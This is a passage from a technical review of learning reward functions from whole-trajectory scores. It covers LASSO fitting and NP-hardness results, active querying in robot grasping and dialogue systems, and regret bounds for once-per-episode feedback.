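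α* is also at least the optimal policy's value divided by the largest absolute true return among the scored trajectories. If the best policy would earn ten times as much as any scored attempt earned or lost, α* is at least 10. The guarantee is therefore weakest when the learner has the most room to improve on its data, which is the situation that makes scoring poor attempts attractive. In practice, the learned policy's own α may be the theorem's most useful quantity, because a designer can compute it without knowing the true weights and a high value indicates that the planner has gone far beyond anything the judge scored.

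### More features than scores

Theorem 1 also requires that p can be built from the scored feature sums. This is always possible when there are at least as many independent trajectories as features. With fewer, most feature sums cannot be built this way, and the scores leave part of the reward undetermined even if the judge makes no errors.

Suppose the learner has one trajectory with the feature sum (4, 2) and a score of 8. The only constraint on the weights is 4w₁ + 2w₂ = 8. Infinitely many weight vectors satisfy it exactly, including (2, 0), (1, 2), (0, 4) and (3, −2). They all give the same prediction for any trajectory whose feature sums are in the same 2:1 ratio, such as 16 for (8, 4). For a trajectory with the feature sum (0, 6), however, these four predict 0, 12, 24 and −12. The score therefore doesn't determine whether a planner that could reach (0, 6) should seek or avoid it.

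Burchfiel and colleagues choose among the candidates with LASSO, which adds to the squared error a penalty of λ times the sum of the weights' absolute sizes. When λ is very small, LASSO in effect picks the exact fit with the smallest such sum:

| Weights | Sum of absolute sizes | Sum of squares |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (2, 0) | 2 | 4 |
| (1.6, 0.8) | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| (1, 2) | 3 | 5 |
| (0, 4) | 4 | 16 |

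LASSO picks (2, 0), which puts all the weight on the first feature. Tikhonov regularisation, which El Asri and colleagues used on their telephone data, penalises the squares of the weights instead, so it would pick (1.6, 0.8) and use both features. LASSO tends to set weights to exactly zero because shrinking a weight by a given amount reduces its penalty equally whether the weight is large or small. Under a squared penalty, shrinking a weight that is already small reduces the penalty very little.

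Burchfiel and colleagues use the penalty as a practical substitute for minimising the number of non-zero weights, which is much harder to compute. The penalty makes sense if the judge cares about only a few of the measured features, but LASSO will still select only a few when the judge cares a little about hundreds of them.

The choice also depends on units. If the second feature is a distance of 2 metres and a programmer records it as 200 centimetres, the equation becomes 4w₁ + 200w₂ = 8. The solution with the smallest sum of absolute weights is now (0, 0.04), so all the weight shifts to distance. Rescaling every feature to a common spread before fitting stops the choice of units from affecting the result, but only a trajectory with a different ratio of features can supply the missing evidence.

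### Asking for a particular feature sum

Since the judge doesn't have to perform the task, the learner can produce its own trajectories for scoring. If it has seen only (4, 2), a trajectory with a very different ratio would be useful. But Burchfiel and colleagues state in Theorem 3 that finding a policy whose average feature sum equals a chosen target is strongly NP-hard. An algorithm that always solved this problem quickly would also quickly solve a large family of famously difficult problems, and most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists. "Strongly" means that the problem remains hard even when all the numbers involved are small.

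The proof uses one of those difficult problems, 3-SAT. An instance is a list of clauses such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The task is to give every variable a single value, true or false, so that each clause has at least one option that holds. Burchfiel and colleagues convert any such list into an MDP with one feature per variable:

1. The environment picks one of the n clauses at random.
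2. The agent chooses one of the clause's three options. If the option needs its variable to be true, that variable's feature is −1. If it needs the variable to be false, the feature is +1.
3. The agent moves to a junction for that variable, which all clauses share. There it takes an exit where the feature is +1, meaning true, or an exit where the feature is −1, meaning false.

The target is an average of zero for every feature. Suppose the agent relies on "A is true" in a of the clauses and on "A is false" in b of them. Its total for A's feature, added up over the clauses, is

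−a + b + (a + b) = 2b if it always takes the "true" exit

−a + b − (a + b) = −2a if it always takes the "false" exit

The total is zero only if the agent never relies on an option that its own exit contradicts. A policy that reaches zero on every feature therefore gives an assignment that satisfies every clause, and any such assignment gives a policy that reaches zero on every feature. The result is strong because all the features are −1, 0 or 1.

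However, the argument works only if the agent always takes the same exit. Suppose one clause relies on A being true and another on A being false. An agent that tosses a coin at A's junction averages zero there, and the −1 and +1 in the clauses cancel. By weighting the coin suitably, an agent can cancel the total for any a and b, so it can hit the target even when no assignment satisfies the clauses. Burchfiel and colleagues define a policy as a rule that may randomise, and the proof fails for such policies.

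In fact, the problem is tractable for randomised policies. Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, work with x(s, a), the expected discounted number of times that the agent takes action a in state s. These numbers must be non-negative and must balance in every state:

Σₐ x(s, a) = P(start in s) + γ Σ x(s′, a) P(s | s′, a)

The last sum runs over all states s′ and actions a from which the agent might arrive. Syed and colleagues prove that any x meeting these conditions belongs to a policy, which takes action a in state s with probability x(s, a) / Σₐ x(s, a). A target feature sum adds one linear equation per feature, Σ φ(s) x(s, a) = target, and linear programming can solve the whole system efficiently. Theorem 3 strengthens an earlier hardness result from *Markov decision processes with multiple objectives* (Chatterjee, Majumdar and Henzinger,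 2006), which showed that the question takes polynomial time for strategies in general but is NP-complete for deterministic strategies without memory.

Even the deterministic case may be manageable at practical sizes, since NP-hardness concerns the worst instances and an engineer's problem may not be one of them. In *Simple Strategies in Multi-Objective MDPs*, Delgrange, Katoen and colleagues (2019) study the related question of whether a deterministic policy can reach given minimum levels on several objectives. They prove that this is NP-complete even with two objectives, but they also used a commercial optimisation program to approximate the full set of best trade-offs for models with tens of thousands of states.

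A learner also probably doesn't need to solve this problem to get useful scores. The abstract of Burchfiel and colleagues says that producing "maximally informative trajectories" is hard, but the theorem is about matching an exact target and includes no measure of information. A judge also scores individual trajectories rather than averages. The coin-tossing agent averages zero on A's feature, but its individual trajectories have totals of −2, 0 or 2. And a learner that has seen only (4, 2) needs a vector that isn't a multiple of it, which doesn't have to be exactly (1, 5). It can often get one by using an ordinary planner to find the policy that collects the most of the second feature.

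When the goal is a particular average, a learner can approach it gradually. The method that Zahavy and colleagues analyse keeps a mix of policies. Each round, it uses the gap between the target and the mix's current average as reward weights, solves the resulting ordinary MDP and blends the new policy into the mix. This is essentially Abbeel and Ng's Projection algorithm with a new analysis. In a variant that also removes unhelpful policies from the mix, the number of rounds grows only logarithmically with the required accuracy.

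### Navigating a satellite image

For their experiments, Burchfiel and colleagues divided an overhead image into a grid of 45 by 30 squares, each 25 pixels wide, which gave an MDP with 1,350 states. They labelled every square by hand with a true reward of 10 for road, 1 for grass, 0 for dirt, −5 for shrubs and −10 for trees. Mixed squares got an approximate average weighted by area. A scripted judge, rather than a person, scored each trajectory by adding up the true rewards and then distorting the total with noise or rounding.

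They reported results as the value of the learned policy divided by the value of the optimal one, both under the true reward. To keep the ratio between 0 and 1, they first subtracted the lowest reward from every reward, which makes trees worth 0, grass 11 and road 20. On that scale, an agent that spends all its time on grass gets 0.55 of what an agent on a road gets, although the original rewards were 1 and 10. If the best policy spends nearly all its time on roads, a ratio of 0.8 corresponds to an average original reward of about 6 out of 10. The plots have no line for an agent that acts at random, so it is hard to tell how much of a given ratio is due to learning.

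In the simpler version of the task, each square had five features, one for each terrain type, such as road or grass. The researchers marked small samples of each type in the image and fitted a statistical model to the colours of their pixels. Each feature was the average probability that the square's pixels showed that terrain. The true rewards of mixed squares were also averages by area, so the true reward was close to a weighted sum of the features, which is the method's main assumption.

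Trajectories began in random squares and continued with random actions. To test quantisation, the researchers rounded the scores of 30 such trajectories to evenly spaced bins. The results got worse with fewer bins, but five bins, as in a five-star rating, still gave a mean ratio above 0.8 over ten trials. With five bins, a score can be wrong by up to a tenth of the scale, so Theorem 2 could guarantee only that the loss stays below a fifth of the scale plus 2ε, and only inside the hull. The rounding errors of 30 varied trajectories probably partly cancelled out, which a worst-case bound can't take into account.

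To test noise, they replaced each true score v with v + ½Uv, where U is a random number between −η and η. The factor of a half means that the largest possible error is half of η:

| η | Largest error, as a share of the true score | Standard deviation of the error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 12.5% | 7% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 14% |
| 1 | 50% | 29% |
| 2 | 100% | 58% |

At the highest noise level, a trajectory with a true return of 40 could get any score from 0 to 80. Nine random trajectories were still enough to learn a policy almost 0.8 times as good as the optimal one. The theorem doesn't explain this result, because δ can be nearly as large as the largest return in the data. The more likely explanation is that the errors average to zero and that there are more scores (nine) than weights to estimate (five).

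The form of the noise also matters. Each error is proportional to the true score, so a trajectory with a true return of 2 gets a score between 0 and 4. A good attempt can therefore get a low score, but a poor attempt can't get a high one. A human judge who wavers by a point or two probably does so for mediocre attempts as well as outstanding ones. Proportional errors are also partly harmless, because if every score were 50% too high, the weights would be too, and the best policy would stay the same. However, the largest errors fall on the trajectories with the most extreme returns, which strongly influence a least-squares fit. The experiment shows that the method tolerates large proportional errors that average out, but a constant bias or a judge whose standards drift could have different effects.

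### Sixty-three thousand features and new terrain

Someone who already knew what mattered chose the five terrain features. In a harder version of the task, Burchfiel and colleagues gave the learner about 63,000 general-purpose image measurements per square. These included colour histograms, 512 "GIST" features that summarise the overall layout of a scene, and the responses of Gabor filters, which detect stripes and edges at particular angles and widths. The learner had at most 30 scored trajectories, so there were roughly 2,000 unknown weights for every score. There were also far more features than squares, so many different weightings could describe the same map.

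The researchers used LASSO with λ set by hand to 0.001. After 30 trajectories with exact scores, the learned policy reached a ratio above 0.88. It still did well at η up to 0.25 (errors of at most 12.5%), but its performance dropped noticeably with more noise. Thirty feature sums can't span 63,000 dimensions, so Theorem 1 would cover the relevant policies only by coincidence. The good result must come from the structure of the task. Roads and trees differ in many correlated ways, so any few measurements that separate them are enough. The researchers didn't compare LASSO with another penalty, so we can't tell from this experiment whether sparsity helped.

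The last experiment tested whether a reward function can transfer to a different agent in a different place. The researchers cut the image in half and collected scored trajectories on the left side from three demonstrators in turn. The first got permanently stuck whenever it entered trees. The second escaped from trees with probability 0.5 at each attempt. The third moved in a random direction half the time. At each step, all three chose the best action with probability 0.75 and otherwise the action 90 degrees clockwise from it. The learner, which moved exactly as it intended, then planned on the right half with a reward fitted to the 63,000 features.

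Although the demonstrators moved differently, distance minimisation needed only the squares each one visited and the score. For example, when the first demonstrator got stuck, its trajectory had many steps in trees and a very low score. This is good evidence about trees, whatever the reason it stayed there. Burchfiel and colleagues report that the learner performed well on the right half with "a reasonable number of trajectories", even though it had not been trained on that terrain.

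The demonstrators in this test chose the best action three times out of four, which is much better than random, so the data probably included more high-scoring routes than in the earlier experiments. The two halves also came from a single photograph, with the same light, season and camera, so a road on the right had much the same colours and textures as a road on the left. The result supports transfer between agents that move differently, but a learner with 63,000 image features might do worse on a photograph taken in winter, because the features LASSO happened to select could correspond to different terrain.

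## Choosing which trajectories a person should score

A robot that learns by trial and error makes far more attempts than a person will want to score. Designing the most informative attempt is difficult, and Burchfiel and colleagues showed that a version of this problem is NP-hard. Choosing among attempts the robot has already made is much easier. Daniel, Viering and colleagues (2014) took this approach in *Active Reward Learning* to teach a robot hand to grasp a box. In one trial, a person scored only 6 of the hand's 150 attempts.

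Their method reduces each attempt to its outcome o, a short list of measurements such as the force at each fingertip. It learns to predict the score from the outcome, without recovering a reward for each step. The robot then searches directly for a policy whose outcomes have high predicted scores.

Daniel and colleagues ask people for numerical scores because a preference between two attempts conveys at most one bit of information. They cite the psychologist George Miller, who concluded from several experiments that people can convey 1.6 to 3.9 bits about something that varies in one dimension, which is enough to distinguish roughly 3 to 15 levels.

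### Predicting a score and its uncertainty

The predictions come from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that attaches a margin of error to each prediction. It assumes that similar outcomes get similar scores, and a formula called a kernel measures the similarity:

k(o, o′) = θ₀² exp(−‖o − o′‖² / 2θ₁²)

Here θ₀ is the typical size of a score before anyone has scored anything, and θ₁ is the distance over which similarity fades. Each score is the outcome's true value to the judge plus random noise, which averages to zero and has variance β. For a new outcome, the predicted value μ and its variance σ² are

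μ(o) = kᵀK⁻¹v

σ²(o) = θ₀² − kᵀK⁻¹k

The vector v holds the scores so far, and k holds the similarity between the new outcome and each scored one. The matrix K holds the similarities among the scored outcomes, with β added to each diagonal entry.

As an invented example, suppose the only measurement is total grip force, with θ₀ = 5, θ₁ = 2 newtons and β = 1. The judge has scored one attempt, at 10 newtons, and given it a 6.

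| Grip force | Predicted value μ | Uncertainty σ | Chance of beating 6 | Chance of beating 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 N | 5.8 | 1.0 | 41% | 1% |
| 11 N | 5.1 | 2.5 | 36% | 12% |
| 12 N | 3.5 | 4.0 | 27% | 13% |
| 16 N | 0.1 | 5.0 | 12% | 6% |

At 10 newtons, the prediction is slightly below 6 because the model attributes part of the score to noise. At 16 newtons, the prediction is almost back to zero and the uncertainty is back to 5, so the score gives almost no information about such a firm grip.

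The noise term also lets the model handle inconsistent scores. If a second attempt at 10 newtons gets a 4, no function can pass through both scores, and without β the matrix K would have no inverse. With β = 1, the prediction becomes 4.9 and σ falls to 0.7. Daniel and colleagues estimate β from the scores themselves by choosing the values of β, θ₀ and θ₁ that make those scores most probable, though an estimate from six scores is likely to be rough.

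Like the least-squares methods, this model does not correct for a judge's bias. If a judge always scores one point too high, the predictions rise near scored outcomes but stay near zero elsewhere, which makes unfamiliar outcomes look worse than they are.

### When to ask for a score

An acquisition rule ranks outcomes by how useful it would be to have them scored. For the grasping task, Daniel and colleagues used the probability of improvement, which is the chance that an outcome is better than the best scored one, f*, by at least a margin ξ:

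PI(o) = Φ((μ(o) − f* − ξ) / σ(o))

Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. The last two columns of the table give this probability for margins of 0 and 2. With a margin of 0, the rule picks the 10-newton grip. That attempt already has a score, so the robot doesn't ask for one and goes back to practising. With a margin of 2, the rule picks the 12-newton grip.

Before asking about an unscored outcome, the robot also checks that σ(o)/√β exceeds a threshold λ. If the ratio is lower, the judge's inconsistency could outweigh the information in the answer. With λ = 3, the robot would ask about 12 newtons, where the ratio is 4.0, but not about 11 newtons, where it is 2.5.

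Oddly, this threshold means the robot asks a noisier judge fewer questions, because a larger β lowers the ratio. The robot also never asks for a second score on the same outcome, so a careless score keeps its influence until scores for similar outcomes outweigh it.

Daniel and colleagues tested these choices on a simulated arm with five joints and a scripted judge. The four acquisition rules they compared led to policies of similar quality. The probability of improvement rule needed the fewest scores, but its final policy was slightly worse than the others. Raising λ from 1.3 to 1.5 halved the number of questions and moderately reduced performance, while changing λ by a factor of ten made learning fail. The noise in these tests was mild, with a standard deviation of 20 against a perfect score of 1,000.

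### Grasping a box

In the main experiment, a five-fingered hand on a robot arm had to pick up a small cardboard box containing metal bars, without a camera or any information about the object. Each cycle went as follows:

1. The robot drew 15 settings of the hand's 15 joints from its current policy, a bell-shaped probability distribution, and tried each grasp.
2. It calculated the fingertip forces, and the Gaussian process predicted a score for each attempt.
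3. The acquisition rule nominated an outcome. If it had no score and passed the threshold, the robot repeated the attempt and a person scored it between −1,000 and 1,000. The program updated its predictions and nominated again, stopping when a nominee had already been scored or fell below the threshold.
4. An algorithm called relative entropy policy search (REPS) weighted the attempts, giving exponentially more weight to higher predicted scores, and fitted a new distribution to them.

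REPS limits how far each new policy can move from the last, which keeps the robot's outcomes similar to those already scored. On real hardware, step 3 can assign a score to the wrong outcome, because the person scores the repeat but the program attaches the score to the measurements from the original attempt. If the box slips only during the repeat, for example, the original attempt receives the score for the slip.

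Daniel and colleagues ran three trials of ten cycles each. They counted a grasp as successful if it held the box when someone nudged it and kept the box's original orientation. The robot learned a successful grasp in all three trials, with 6, 12 and 27 human scores. In the last trial, a thumb joint failed after about 80 attempts and the learned grasp stopped working. The robot's new attempts produced unfamiliar outcomes with high uncertainty, so it requested more human scores and found another grasp.

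For comparison, the researchers wrote a reward by hand that aimed for a certain total force. The robot learned to lift the box with this reward, reliably in two trials and in 10 of the last 15 attempts in the third, but it didn't keep the box's orientation. They call this reward naive, so the result is little evidence of what a careful engineer could achieve with the same measurements.

They then gave the robot a wooden pestle and the scores from the first box trial. It learned a robust grasp without any new scores, so six scores from a person were enough for both objects. However, this was a single trial, and the pestle was similar in size to the box. The journal version also discloses that the human experts in the robot experiments were its authors. They knew what the algorithm needed, and other people's scores might be less consistent.

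### Scoring outcomes instead of steps

A model that predicts the value of a whole outcome doesn't assume that a judge adds up rewards over time. If one of the measurements is the hardest impact during an attempt, the model can learn that one bad collision ruins the whole attempt, although the smooth kernel would make a sudden drop in score more gradual.

A few outcome measurements are also easier to learn from than the robot's full set of controls. The simulated arm had 100 control parameters but only five outcome measurements. When Daniel and colleagues predicted scores directly from the 100 parameters, they had not found a good policy after 50 scores. The outcome-based method did significantly better.

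However, a score doesn't show which part of an attempt earned it. With a reward for each state, a planner could combine the good beginning of one attempt with the good ending of another. Here, the robot has to try whole attempts until one turns out well. The person gave only six scores in the first trial, which saved them a lot of time, but the robot still made 150 grasps.

A reward computed from five fingertip forces also transfers less widely than Burchfiel and colleagues' learned reward, which described terrain and so still applied to an agent that moved differently. The fingertip reward can help the same hand with a new object, but it would be of little use to a gripper with two fingers.

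### Asking only if the answer would change the policy

The probability of improvement doesn't account for how the robot will use the score. In the simulated reaching task, the robot kept asking for scores after its policy had stopped improving. The journal version, *Active Reward Learning with a Novel Acquisition Function* (Daniel, Kroemer and colleagues, 2015), proposed a rule called expected policy divergence to prevent this.

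For each candidate outcome, the program simulates two answers, one standard deviation above and below the predicted score. It computes the policy the robot would adopt after each answer and compares it with the one the robot would adopt without asking, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different two probability distributions are. The robot asks only if the average divergence exceeds a threshold.

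In the reaching task, the new rule matched the earlier one's performance with fewer scores, and it requested no more once the policy had converged, after about 400 attempts. In a simulated task where the robot had to swing a hanging pole upright, the new rule needed less than half as many scores and performed slightly better. A real robot then learned the swing in all three trials, with about eight human scores on average.

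The journal version adds β to σ², so σ/√β can never fall below 1, and the same threshold is less strict than under the 2014 formula. With λ = 1.1, an outcome now passes if its uncertainty before this addition is above about 0.46 times the noise, whereas the 2014 formula required 1.1 times the noise.

### Success ratings from telephone callers

In a telephone system, the scores come from callers, who are often careless. *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Su, Gašić and colleagues, 2016) applies selective questioning to a system that recommends restaurants in Cambridge. Paid callers received a task, such as finding an expensive English restaurant and its address, and then said whether they had found all the information they were looking for. Some forgot to ask for the address but still reported success.

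A Gaussian process needs inputs of fixed length, but calls vary in length. Su and colleagues described each turn with 74 numbers, including the caller's likely intention and the system's reply. They then trained one neural network to process the turns forwards and backwards and compress the call into 64 numbers, and a second to reconstruct the turns from those numbers. This training required no ratings, but it used 8,565 earlier calls, which a new service wouldn't have.

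The Gaussian process then predicts the probability of success as Φ(μ/√(1 + σ²)). After an initial period with more questions, the system asked the caller only when this probability was between 0.15 and 0.85. For example, if μ = 1.5, the probability is 0.91 when σ = 0.5, so the system doesn't ask, but 0.75 when σ = 2, so it does. The dialogue policy's reward was 20 points for a success, reported or predicted, minus one point per turn.

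Su and colleagues trained three policies on 850 calls each. The system asked for 454 ratings in 2,550 calls, or about 150 per policy, which saved 82% of the questions. They compared it with three other sources of success labels, and callers' own ratings gave these success rates, with one standard error:

| Source of success labels | Calls 400–500 | Calls 500–850 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ratings that agreed with a check of the task | 85.0% ± 2.1 | – |
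| Network trained on simulated calls | 89.0% ± 1.8 | – |
| Every caller's rating | 90.7% ± 1.7 | 87.1% ± 1.0 |
| Gaussian process with selective questions | 91.7% ± 1.6 | 90.9% ± 0.9 |

In the later calls, selective questioning did significantly better than asking everyone. Su and colleagues plausibly attribute this to the noise model, but they didn't test it separately from the selection of questions.

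The predictions were least accurate for failed calls. Of the 2,096 calls without a question, callers rated 204 as failures, and the model predicted failure for only 52% of these. It rewarded the policy for the other hundred or so as if they had succeeded. Some of the callers' ratings may have been wrong, but selecting questions by uncertainty leaves the model's confident mistakes uncorrected, because the system collects no feedback on those calls.

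### Selective questioning since 2025

Recent research on choosing what to ask people has mostly dealt with comparisons or single steps rather than scores for whole trajectories. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes active learning as choosing which comparisons to request.

Daniel and colleagues had no learned model to predict the outcome of an untried policy. Park and Collins (2026) add one in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, so their method, for assistive devices such as exoskeletons, can design a new attempt to ask the user about. It uses preferences, and they tested it only on simulated users. Dennler (2026), in *Improving through Interaction*, worked with people and physical robots and found that the most informative trajectories are easy to tell apart but often poor. Dennler's method looks for trajectories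 that are both easy to tell apart and good, so that people see the robot improve as they rank its attempts.

Other methods select states or segments instead of whole trajectories. *Which Rewards Matter?* (2025) and *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) study which states to label on a fixed budget to get the best policy. *COLLIE* (2026) favours segments whose states are far from those that people have already labelled.

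*Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025) addresses unreliable judges with an agent that asks several trainers whether the actions it was most uncertain about were right or wrong, and estimates how reliable each trainer is. The method builds on a rule in which each "right" from a trainer who is correct 80% of the time multiplies the weight on that action by 0.8/0.2 = 4, while a trainer who guesses at random has no effect. With simulated trainers, the agent learned faster in most tasks.

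The benefit of choosing which trajectories a person scores depends on how well the model estimates its own uncertainty. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) sends a reward model's uncertain cases to a stronger language model, which worked better than sending random cases. But *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) found that a small margin between a judge's scores is a poor sign of uncertainty, because it also reflects how difficult the prompt is. Selecting cases by this margin achieved 5% of the possible gain, compared with 26% when selecting by the width of the judge's stated confidence intervals. Random selection was only modestly worse than the best available method.

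## What one score per episode costs a learner

An agent that receives a reward at every step can immediately tell which action lost it points. With one score per episode (one complete attempt at the task), it has to infer the step rewards from totals. Theorists have studied how much this slows learning, mostly in the online setting, where the agent chooses its own behaviour, receives a score and adjusts before the next episode.

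Regret is the usual measure of how much return an agent loses while learning. Each episode adds the difference between the best policy's expected return and that of the policy the agent used. If the best policy has an expected return of 10 and the agent's first three policies have expected returns of 4, 7 and 9, the regret after three episodes is 6 + 3 + 1 = 10. If regret grows in proportion to √K over K episodes, the average loss per episode shrinks as 1/√K, so four times as many episodes halve it.

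### Learning rewards from visit counts

*Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (Efroni, Merlis and Mannor, 2020) considers an MDP with S states, A actions and H steps per episode. Each step gives a random reward between 0 and 1, and the agent sees only the undiscounted sum. This is the linear model from the earlier sections with one feature for each state-action pair. The feature sum ψ counts the visits to each pair, the weights w are the pairs' average rewards, and the score is v = w·ψ + η. The noise η averages to zero, as El Asri and colleagues also assume, and its standard deviation is at most √H/2, or at most 5 points for a 100-step episode.

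The agent estimates w by least squares with a penalty on large weights. It also keeps a confidence set, which contains the true weights with high probability after every episode:

(w − ŵ)ᵀM(w − ŵ) ≤ ℓ², where M = λI + Σ ψψᵀ

Here λ is the strength of the penalty, I is the identity matrix and ℓ grows roughly as √(SAH). The set is narrow only for combinations of weights that the scores have tested. For a policy with expected visit counts μ, the error in the predicted return is at most ℓ√(μᵀM⁻¹μ). The agent therefore only needs to predict the returns of policies it might use, and can do so without identifying every reward separately.

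Suppose there are two pairs, λ = 1, and the agent has completed eight episodes, each with three visits to pair 1 and one visit to pair 2. The square root then takes these values:

| Visits to pair 1 | Visits to pair 2 | √(μᵀM⁻¹μ) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 3 | 2.54 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.95 |

The agent can predict the return of its usual behaviour seven times more precisely than that of the reverse mixture.

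### Why optimism is hard to compute

A standard way to explore is to be optimistic and choose the policy with the highest return still consistent with the data. Here, the agent maximises ŵ·μ + ℓ√(μᵀM⁻¹μ). It loses little if the policy turns out well, and otherwise uses the score to correct its estimate.

Planners normally find the best policy by dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last step and picks the best action in each state. This requires an objective that adds up over steps, and the uncertainty term doesn't. In the example, a visit to pair 2 on its own has an uncertainty of 0.95, but adding it to three visits to pair 1 lowers the uncertainty from 1.00 to 0.35, so no fixed bonus per visit can reproduce both results.

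The agent would have to compare whole policies. With S states, A actions and H steps per episode, there are A^(SH) deterministic policies, so 100 states, 4 actions and 10 steps give 4^1000. Efroni and colleagues note that the task requires maximising a convex function, which is NP-hard in general, but they don't prove that this particular case is NP-hard.

They use Thompson sampling to avoid the problem. Before each episode, the agent draws random weights from a bell-shaped distribution centred on ŵ, with covariance proportional to M⁻¹. The draws vary most for the combinations that the scores have tested least, so the agent still explores. Once it has drawn the weights, every pair has a single reward, so dynamic programming works again. If the transitions are also unknown, the agent adds a bonus of about H/√n to a pair it has visited n times. Each pair can have its own bonus because the agent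 observes transitions directly at every step.

Efroni and colleagues prove the following upper bounds for single scores and compare them with the best possible rate for per-step rewards. The last column gives the coefficient of √K in an MDP with 100 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Feedback and method | Regret | Multiplier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward at every step, unknown transitions | H√(SAK) | 200 |
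| One score, known transitions, optimism | SAH√K | 4,000 |
| One score, known transitions, sampling | (SA)^(3/2) H√K | 80,000 |
| One score, unknown transitions, sampling | S² A^(3/2) H^(3/2) √K | 2.5 million |

The last rate assumes that SA is at least H. All four rates grow as √K, so giving only one score per episode raises the multiplier but doesn't change the dependence on K. The bounds are a poor guide to how many scores a person would have to give. Even with the multiplier of 4,000, it takes 16 million episodes for the bound on the average loss to fall to one point out of a possible ten, whereas Liu and colleagues' simulated arm learned to press a button from about three hundred scores.

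Some of the gap in the table comes from the algorithms or their analysis. *Near-optimal Regret Using Policy Optimization in Online MDPs with Aggregate Bandit Feedback* (2025) proves a rate of H²√(SAK) for known transitions, even if an adversary changes the rewards between episodes. In the example, this rate gives a multiplier of 2,000. The paper also proves a matching lower bound for that setting. The rate equals the best one known for the same family of algorithms with per-step feedback. *Near-Optimal Regret in Linear MDPs with Aggregate Bandit Feedback* (2024) extends √K regret to MDPs described by a list of features, so the agent doesn't have to learn about every state separately.

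### One yes or no per episode

A judge may say only whether an attempt succeeded. Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2021), in *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, assume that the probability of a "yes" follows a logistic curve:

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = w·φ(τ)

The features φ(τ) describe the whole trajectory, like Daniel and colleagues' outcome measurements, and needn't be sums over steps.

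Even if z is a sum over steps, the probability of success isn't, and the best action can depend on what happened earlier. Suppose that before the last step an agent can leave z unchanged or gamble, with equal chances of adding or subtracting 3:

| z before the last step | P(yes) if unchanged | P(yes) after gambling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −3 | 5% | 25% |
| 3 | 95% | 75% |

The agent should gamble only when it is behind, but it may be in the same physical state whether it is behind or ahead, so a policy that looks only at the current state can't do this.

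Chatterji and colleagues prove that an optimistic algorithm's regret is, apart from logarithms and a term that doesn't grow with √K, at most

[H√((H + S)SA) + H² + √(κd)(d³ + B^(3/2))] · √K

Here d is the number of trajectory features and B is a known limit on the size of z. The constant κ is the reciprocal of the logistic curve's smallest slope. It is at most about e^B, which is roughly 150 for B = 5 and 22,000 for B = 10. Where the curve is nearly flat, attempts of different quality almost always get the same label, so each label carries little information.

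The algorithm must also find an optimistic policy that depends on history, and computing one may take too long. A version that runs in polynomial time requires features that add up over steps and policies that can explore every direction of the feature space. It also uses some episodes only to explore, so its regret grows as K^(2/3). Over a million episodes, K^(2/3) is 10,000, compared with 1,000 for √K.

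When labels are binary, splitting an episode into shorter pieces and labeling each one helps the learner. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (2025) divides each episode into m equal segments and finds that regret depends on exp(H·r_max/(2m)), where H is the number of steps in an episode and r_max is the largest step reward. If H·r_max is 10, this factor is 148 for one label per episode, 12 for two and 2.7 for five. With summed scores, more segments barely help, because a sum doesn't flatten out at the extremes as the probability of a positive label does. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (2026) finds the same contrast in linear MDPs. Grading an attempt in parts is therefore probably worthwhile when a person can give only a pass or a fail, but it adds little when they can give reliable totals.

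### When the gap is polynomial

In offline learning, the agent has a fixed set of scored trajectories and can't collect more. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, fit a reward function to the totals by least squares, use it to fill in the missing step rewards, and pass the data to any ordinary offline algorithm. With n trajectories and returns between 0 and 1, the error in any policy's predicted return is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most a constant times

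H^(3/2) · √(C · ln(|R|/δ) / n)

|R| is the number of candidate reward functions, which must include the true one. The dependence on n matches El Asri and colleagues' d/n rate for squared errors.

C measures how well the data cover the new policy's behavior. It is the largest ratio, over all steps and state-action pairs, of how often the new policy visits a pair to how often that pair appears in the data. Earlier analyses often used the same ratio for whole trajectories, which can be much larger. Suppose a task has 20 steps with two actions at each, the state records only the step number, and the actions in the data were chosen uniformly at random. A policy that always takes action 1 visits each of its pairs twice as often as they appear in the data, so C = 2. Its complete trajectory occurs in the data with probability 1 in 2²⁰, so the ratio for trajectories is about a million.

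C can also be small when no scored attempt is excellent, because the good steps can be scattered over many mediocre attempts. Burchfiel and colleagues' convex-hull condition, by contrast, requires at least one trajectory as good as the best policy's average.

It is surprising that coverage of single steps is enough, because errors in the fitted rewards can cancel within the scored trajectories and might not cancel under a new policy. Jia and colleagues show that the Markov property limits this. Imagine two routes into a doorway and two routes out, with errors a₁ and a₂ on the way in and b₁ and b₂ on the way out. Since the way out doesn't depend on the way in, the data contain all four combinations. If the fitted totals are right for all of them, then

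a₁ + b₁ = a₁ + b₂ = a₂ + b₁ = a₂ + b₂ = 0

so a₁ = a₂ and b₁ = b₂. Any new policy that uses these routes through the doorway then gets the same cancellation. The argument loses its force if the state records the full history, like the text a language model has written so far, because the ratios for steps and trajectories then coincide.

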